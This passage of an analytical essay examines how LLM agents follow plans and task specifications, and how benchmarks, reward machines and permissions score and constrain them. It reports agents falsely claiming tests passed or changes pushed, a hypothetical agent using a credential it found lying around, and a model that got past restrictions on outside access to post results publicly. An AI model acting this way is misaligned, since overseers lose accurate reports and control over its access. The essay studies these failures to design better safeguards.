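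Finally, the study leaves out sessions in which the agent stated no plan. These made up more than half of the total and may well have involved different work. For example, an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake has little reason to state a plan.

The finding that agents often leave out planned steps probably holds despite these objections, although the exact share depends on the classification. It only weakly supports Suchman, because the planning model allows revision and Bratman's partial plans allow people to reconsider. The researchers also did not edit any of the plans, so the study cannot show whether the plans influenced the agents.

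The claim that reports drift towards abandoned plans is plausible but unproven, and individual cases are more convincing than the correlation. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, and another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository when the log contained no such command. In a sample of 99 claims that simple rules could not match to the log, the researchers found support for only 36. Because the sample was drawn from these difficult claims, it provides little evidence of how often reports in general go wrong. It does show that an agent can report an action that should have happened but did not.

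### Keeping to a plan in controlled tests

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because each run has one task and no user to change it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each of three models write a plan. They then put the plan in the model's input and let the model choose its actions one at a time. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

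On three of the four benchmarks, agents did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. They kept to short plans much more often than to longer ones. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the share was 36–50% for plans of four or five steps and 5–21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are approximate, because the program agreed only weakly with two people who judged 100 of the runs, though the two people agreed with each other no better.

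Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that enforced different kinds of plan. These are the success rates in ALFWorld:

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated plan | 44% | 54% | 11% |
| Its own plan as text in the input | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| A program enforces the plan without revision | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| A program revises the plan after each step | 63% | 66% | 55% |
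| A program splits the task and delegates the parts | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| A program tries several plans and keeps the best run | 92% | 80% | 50% |

Putting a model's own plan in its input made little difference for any of the three models. Strictly enforcing the plan helped Gemma enormously, DeepSeek somewhat and Qwen hardly at all, and all three did better still when the program could revise the plan. The agents in the last row had several attempts at each task, so that row is not a fair comparison. Three attempts with the delegating program succeeded at least as often as choosing the best result from the other arrangements.

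Another language model graded the plans, and its grades were only weakly correlated with whether the agent succeeded, at no stronger than 0.18. This may be partly because most of the plans received high grades, so the grades varied little.

### When it helps to make a plan

An agent has to decide when to plan as well as what to do with the plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, first released in 2025, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) treat a new plan as worth making when its improvement over the old one outweighs the drawbacks of replanning. These include the text the model has to write, any delay, and the instability that results if the agent keeps changing plans.

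The researchers tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on two tasks. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. In the other task, it searches a network for a target but can see only the part nearby. The model never planned, planned at every step, or planned at fixed intervals, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

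On both tasks, the model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network search, agents that planned at every step were the most likely to go back to the place they had just left, and agents that never planned also did this often. A plan therefore seems to have steadied the agent's behaviour, as long as the agent kept it for a while.

How often an agent should plan depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network search when it planned often than when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the task was easy for it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) supplied plans to programming agents in *From Plan to Action* and found that a bad plan can be worse than none.

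Paglieri and colleagues wanted an agent that could decide when to plan. They first tried prompting, but models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. So they trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. It first learned from 1,024 recorded games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned at various intervals. It then played Crafter itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards behaviour that earned more reward.

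| Model | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70b, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70b, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70b, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8b, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8b, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8b, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
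| 8b, both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both stages of training, the small model scored slightly higher than the best version of the large one and wrote 85% less text. But when it skipped the first stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, planning made it worse. The model had to acquire the ability to use a plan, much as Suchman's canoeist needs skills that her plan does not supply.

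The trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps. It replaced 41% for reasons that another language model judged to be good, such as a monster appearing or food running low. The two groups may overlap, because the judge was also told to count a new plan as justified if the old one was complete. Even so, a low completion rate does not necessarily mean the agent failed, because one that finished every plan while a monster attacked it would probably score worse.

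Paglieri and colleagues call the gradual loss of a plan's usefulness *plan drift*. They argue that a detailed plan goes out of date sooner than a general one but gives clearer guidance while it lasts. This fits Suchman's defence of vague plans, though she tends to play down the drawback that they give less clear guidance.

When the researchers penalized the agent for every token of planning, it planned less and its score hardly changed. They suggest that training had by then built much of the planning into the agent's ordinary choices. A person could still direct the agent by replacing its written plan with another. With human plans, it collected a diamond, the hardest achievement in the game, which it never did alone. This took about 20 attempts, so it doesn't show that a person could steer the agent reliably.

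One of the trained agent's own plans was sensible but failed because the agent tried to make an item without checking that it had access to the furnace it needed.

### Plans checked against a formal model

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models respect preconditions. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in a formal planning language descended from STRIPS-style action descriptions. The models saw only an ordinary English version, which included the requirements and effects of every action. A program used the formal version to check each action and determine whether the model had reached the goal.

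The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital patients to beds. Ten of the 50 were impossible, for example because someone had removed the only truck in the destination city. In the *offline* condition, a model had to write a complete plan before anything happened. In the *online* condition, it acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state at any time. An action whose preconditions did not hold ended the attempt. The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

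The best offline combination, GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 possible tasks, or 77.5%. The best online agent used the same model and solved 16, or 40%. All four models did worse online.

This is odd because the online agent could have requested the full task description, written the same plan as the offline model and then carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent working this way would do at least as well as the offline planner if it had enough steps, and they allowed enough for every successful offline plan. The shortfall therefore came from the agents, including the way their software presented the task to the model, and not from the environment.

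The agents asked for the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to ask when unsure. Unmet preconditions accounted for 84% of the online failures. But the online agents did worse than the offline planners, which could not check anything, so the lack of checking can't explain the difference. The researchers think a more likely cause is that the online agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

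A second model call that reviewed each action before the agent took it did not help. It received only the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state itself. On tasks that could be completed, 15% of attempts with this reviewer ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% for the basic agent, because each rejected proposal used up a step.

The models also rarely noticed when a task was impossible, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which the robot had no working gripper. The models made the opposite mistake, claiming that no plan existed for a possible task, only once in 1,440 attempts.

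These results do not contradict Suchman, because the tasks were as predictable as the simulated worlds of the first planning programs, where it makes sense to work everything out first. The failures do not support her argument either, since the English description stated the preconditions that the agents violated. The test was also severe, because it ended an attempt at the first mistake. A robot that fails to lift a box can usually try something else, and the researchers accept that a more forgiving test would favour the online agents.

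The four models were also old by the time the study appeared. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models 360 much harder tasks, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234, using far less computing power. With every meaningful name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

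Older models' low offline scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the formal description directly and asked only for finished plans, so their results don't show whether a newer agent would check the state before it acts.

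## Which parts of a task specification should bind an agent

Agents will depart from the procedures people give them, and some departures will be improvements. The people giving the procedures have to decide which parts should *bind* the agent, meaning that a departure counts as a failure even when the work turns out well.

Suchman's argument is about what plans do, not what anyone is obliged to do, so it cannot settle on its own which parts of a specification should bind an agent. A launch team has a duty to complete its countdown whether or not the countdown fully determines what the team does. But her argument does show that a specification's author takes a risk by making steps binding, because some cases will not fit them.

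### Four parts of a specification

Suppose a company wants an agent to update a *dependency*, a package of code from elsewhere that its own software relies on. This package lets an online shop take card payments, and version 5 corrects a security fault. The specification might have four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and finishing condition | Correct the security fault. The work is finished when the shop's code uses version 5 and can still take payments. |
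| Limits that hold in every situation | Use only the credentials supplied for this task. Do not change the live shop. |
| Default steps, with reasons | 1. Read the release notes, to learn what has changed. 2. Change the version number in the project's list of packages, so that every developer gets version 5. 3. Install it, to see whether it conflicts with other packages. 4. Run all the tests, to find out whether payments still work. 5. Save the change with a summary, so that colleagues know what happened. |
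| Conditions for stopping to ask | Ask if you cannot finish without breaking a limit, or if you cannot tell which result the company wants. |

AI Engineer's *Agent Engineering*, a guide for software developers, makes a similar division. In its example, an agent must find out why a computing job failed. The specification states the required outcome, the effects the agent is allowed to have, the constraints on it and when it should ask, and it labels the procedure optional. The guide also warns that permission to investigate does not include permission to repair.

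Suchman's argument mainly supports treating the default steps as less binding, because the agent has to work out what each step requires in the case at hand and may find that one is impossible. Knowing the reason for a step helps with this, as a reason for lifting the tumbler "straight out" might have helped the children who tipped it. An agent that cannot run the payment tests can use the reason for step 4 to work out what it needs to learn another way.

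Under this argument, the agent is still bound by the purpose of the task. A shopper who comes home with pork chops when his list says bacon has made a mistake, however sensibly he went round the shop. The finishing condition needs interpretation, since "take payments" might or might not include giving refunds. That ambiguity is a reason to write the condition more carefully, but the agent still has to meet it.

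The argument is also no reason to relax the limits. They may matter most in situations nobody anticipated, where the agent has no suitable steps to follow and is more likely to improvise.

If no set of steps can cover everything, it becomes more important to specify when the agent should ask. Any list of those occasions will also be incomplete, so the specification's author has to state some of them generally, as in the table. AI Engineer's guide gives a useful test of whether the agent lacks a fact or does not know what the person wants. The agent should look up when a job ran, but ask which of two failed jobs the person meant, since a search can't establish that.

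### Three runs and three checks

Several of the shop's tests send practice payments to the card company's test server. The server requires a *credential*, a password or key that shows who is connecting, and the company has not given the agent one. Version 5 also requires a currency code with every payment. The release notes do not mention this requirement, and the shop's software does not supply the code.

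Agent A follows all five steps. At step 4 it starts the full set of tests. The payment tests stop because they have no credential, and the others pass. A has run the tests, as the step requires, so it saves the change. The shop's code can no longer take payments. This is one of the failures described earlier, in which an agent follows every step but misses the purpose.

Agent B replaces step 4. It runs the tests that need no credential, then tries the payment tests on a simulator that comes with the package. When the simulator rejects the payments, B finds that the currency code is missing and adds it, after which the shop's code works. In its summary, B says that it used the simulator and suggests that somebody with a credential repeat the tests on the real server.

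Agent C also takes all five steps. It finds a developer's credential in a file elsewhere on the computer, uses it to run the payment tests, discovers the same fault and corrects it. The code it saves is identical to B's.

A *limit check* judges a run by whether the agent did anything that the specification forbids. Together with the step check and the outcome check, it gives these results:

| Run | Step check | Outcome check | Limit check |
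|---|---|---|---|
| A: all five steps, software broken | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B: one step replaced, software works | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C: all five steps, software works, credential not permitted | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each run passes two checks and fails one, so an average would give them all the same score. Requiring all three checks would reject every run. If the company requires the steps and the outcome, it selects C, the only run in which the agent used someone else's credential. If it requires the outcome and the limits and treats the steps as defaults, it selects B.

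The three checks do not cover everything the company cares about. If B had claimed it ran the tests on the real server, its scores would be the same, but nobody would know to repeat the tests. The company also has to compare the summary with the log, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents sometimes report tests they did not run.

The checks also give an agent no credit for stopping at the right moment. If there were no simulator and a fourth agent stopped at step 4 to ask for a credential, it would fail both the step check and the outcome check, even though it had followed the specification exactly. A company that scored only outcomes would prefer C.

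### Reward machines

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some of its behaviour, has a formal way to write a step check. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a small machine that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards based on its state. In its simple form, it has a set of states, a starting state, some final states, and rules for moving between states and giving rewards.

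In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Start | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office, with no decoration there | End | 1 |

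A robot that goes to the office before getting the coffee earns nothing, because the reward machine is still in its starting state. The machine checks only the events its author chose, so the robot may take any route between the coffee and the office. The rows about decorations act as a limit check. A reward machine can also express an outcome check, since a machine with a single state can represent any reward that depends only on the latest action and its immediate result.

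We could write the five steps of the dependency update as a chain of states. A and C would reach the end, while B would get stuck before step 4. Adding a row that ends the run when an agent uses an unauthorised credential would stop C. Adding a row that accepts the simulator in place of the server would let B continue, but the author would have to anticipate the simulator.

The machine also relies on a *labelling function*, a program that determines which events have happened. A passes step 4 if this program counts the tests as run once an agent starts them, but fails if the program requires every test to finish. The machine specifies exactly what follows from each event, but somebody still has to decide what counts as running the tests. A later version, described in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), separates an accepting state for success from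 a rejecting state for unrecoverable failures.

### How benchmarks score agents

Many agent benchmarks rely mainly on outcome checks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each program can examine only the files and settings the agent leaves behind, and it must not require any format or method that the task does not prescribe. Such a program would treat B and C alike. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, gives partial credit. It compares the final state with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so agents can solve a task in different ways.

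People who write outcome checks can also fail to foresee a good solution. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution, and in 4.7% the agent could not have completed the task as the benchmark presented it. The problem varied a lot between benchmarks. In the first OSWorld, the checkers wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, while the researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs of WorkArena, whose checkers look up particular records and fields. The researchers sampled only failures, so they could not measure how often a benchmark passes a run that it should reject.

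Other studies have looked for runs like C's among the successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. They call a success *corrupt* if the agent got the right result but broke a rule or served the customer badly. They found that 27–78% of the successes were corrupt. When they required an agent to succeed without any such violation in all four attempts at a task, no model succeeded on more than 24% of tasks.

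In these figures, Cao and colleagues counted unauthorised actions along with cases where an agent misstated a policy, ignored a customer's preference or left a question unanswered. GPT-5 made most of the judgments and was also one of the three models they tested. Even so, the lower figure is high enough to matter to a company that has to answer for how its agents reach their results.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a case in which a customer of a simulated airline asked an agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and received the benchmark's full score. AgentPex, a program the researchers built to check runs against rules, gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had not looked up the bookings again to confirm they were gone.

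Looking them up again is a sensible precaution, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. But AgentPex took this requirement from a plan it had predicted from the task and the agent's instructions, and the agent never saw that plan. AgentPex also deducted points because the agent told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. A step check can therefore penalize behavior that few customers or airlines would mind.

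*DynSTEER* (2026) makes a related criticism of benchmarks that compare each run with a single reference path, because they penalise agents for taking other legitimate routes. B would lose points on such a benchmark. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by listing the effects an agent must produce, the order in which some of them must occur, and some forbidden actions, which it calls minefields. An effect can have more than one acceptable tool, though only 15.5% of the 4,651 effects do. Of the benchmarks described here, this one comes closest to scoring the four-part specification. B would pass if the simulator were listed as an acceptable tool.

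The agents in *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cannot make up for a broken limit by doing the rest of the task well. The benchmark calculates each score as follows:

Score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors the researchers introduce, and α and β add up to 1. If the agent takes any forbidden action, safety is 0 and so is the whole score. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) uses a similar rule. C would get zero under either system, as long as somebody had listed using other people's credentials as forbidden. Claw-Eval lists forbidden actions for 86 of its 300 tasks. The rule also gives zero for both minor and disastrous violations, so it is more useful to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent than to a company trying to improve one.

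A scoring system needs good records to apply such a rule. Ye and colleagues built a system that detects safety violations using logs of the agent's actions and of the services it contacted. They found that an ordinary language-model judge missed 44% of the violations this system detected.

### The case for binding steps

A company can have good reasons to require particular steps even from a competent agent.

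One reason to make a step binding is that the company may have to show an auditor that somebody made a check, such as the age check before a driving test. The booking looks the same whether or not anyone made the check, so the company needs a record of it.

Some work also has to be repeatable. A laboratory that wants to compare samples from different months has to prepare them all the same way, even if other ways are also good.

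The order of steps can matter because one step can destroy what another is meant to protect. If an agent deletes old customer records before making a backup, it has taken both steps, but the backup does not contain the records. Countdowns and the procedures Schmidt calls scripts bind people to an order partly for reasons like this.

Several agents may also depend on each other's work. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a conventional planning program fix the sequence of steps and leave the details to language-model agents. For a conference trip, the planner decides which bookings to make, and an agent chooses each flight or hotel. Retrying is enough to fix a failed booking, but a successful booking that violates the plan, such as a flight that clashes with the rest of the schedule, is harder to deal with. A monitoring program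 therefore checks every booking and has the planner make a new plan if necessary.

The four-part division can accommodate most of these reasons without making every step binding. The company can add a record of the age check to the finishing condition. It can also set a limit that no record may be deleted until a backup contains it. The agent can then choose how to make the backup. Repeatability, however, requires the whole sequence. A company that needs it should probably have a program run the steps, since Oota and colleagues found that agents often fail to carry out even their own plans in order.

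The remaining argument for binding steps is that an agent free to improvise may exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it several weeks before the report, with new tests and closer monitoring. The report is a developer's account of its own model and gives no frequency for such incidents, but it shows that they happen.

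One incident in the report suggests that making steps binding would not always help. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were told to submit theirs publicly. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results there. Like C, it broke a limit to complete a written step. A specification that ranked limits above steps would have made clear which instruction to follow, although the model might still have disobeyed.

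Strictly binding steps could have stopped C if the rule required the agent to halt as soon as any step was impossible with the means provided. An agent under that rule has no reason to search for a credential. But the rule would also have stopped B. It is worth adopting where an unauthorised action would do much more harm than a delay and somebody is available to answer the agent's questions.

### Limits the agent reads and permissions the environment enforces

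Someone who accepts Suchman's argument about steps could object that limits are instructions too, and so are also incomplete. For example, a limit might allow an agent to use only credentials "supplied for this task", but leave unclear whether that includes a credential in the project's own folder, in a file labelled "for tests". Another rule could settle that case but would leave others open. If incompleteness is a reason not to bind an agent to its steps, it seems to be a reason not to bind it to its limits either.

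Limits do need interpretation, but an agent can usually follow a limit, unlike a step, by doing nothing. If it recognises that it is unsure about a limit, it can stop and ask, so the doubt need only cause a delay. But an agent told never to leave the shop offline for more than a minute may break that limit by stopping halfway through a repair, and an agent that asks about every small doubt will save its users very little work.

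Some evidence suggests that written limits work when they are explicit. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless requests that they could complete without exceeding their authority. In one, an agent had to tidy a folder that contained rubbish, project files and the only copy of some production credentials. An agent that deleted everything would pass a check that looked only for the rubbish. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code took unauthorised actions in 17.1% of cases when it was not told what the user had authorised, and in none when it was told.

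The people who designed these scenarios knew what could go wrong in them, but a user who has forgotten about the backup won't think to protect it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given such a statement only has to match its actions to the text, not infer what the user would allow. The rates without a statement are also not estimates of how often agents take unauthorised actions in everyday use. *SNARE* (2026), a later system that searches for scenarios likely to provoke such actions, found them in 19.51% of its harmless tasks, and the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

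A company can also have the environment enforce a limit. If the agent's account cannot open files containing other people's credentials, the agent cannot use those credentials, however it interprets its instructions. The limit also does not depend on the agent remembering its instructions, which OpenAI found its models did less well during long runs.

But an enforced permission is a plan as program, so it is open to the kind of mismatch with the situation that Suchman wanted designers to investigate. The two kinds of limit therefore have different costs when something unforeseen happens:

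| Unforeseen situation | Limit the agent reads | Permission the environment enforces |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to do harm | The agent may recognise that the limit covers it, or may miss this | The software allows it unless an existing rule happens to block it |
| A good reason to do something forbidden | The agent may ask, or may make an exception it had no authority to make | The software refuses, and the work waits until a person changes the permission |

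In the tidying task, the agent needs permission to delete files in the folder. Software that grants this permission will also let it delete the credentials file, unless somebody has marked that file as protected. An agent that reads "do not delete anything we might need" may notice what the file contains. An enforced permission may also leave a leaked credential usable until somebody wakes up, if the agent that finds the leak is not allowed to cancel the credential.

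The software around a model can also make it stop and ask. Qu and colleagues compared four agent products. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products did so in 5.4–27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the four products. The products also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not account for whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that stopped early could score well. Still, the comparison suggests that a company cannot judge this risk from the model alone.

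Asking the user also has a drawback: users who see many false alarms may begin to approve everything without looking, and asking would then give very little protection. OpenAI's new monitoring program reviews the whole series of an agent's actions, because each one can look acceptable even when the series is not. It can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

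In the shop's case, the company should keep other people's credentials and the live system out of the agent's reach, since the agent needs neither to update the package and a mistake with either could be hard to undo. The company should also write both limits down, because the software blocks only the routes somebody anticipated, and an agent that has read the limits may recognise others.
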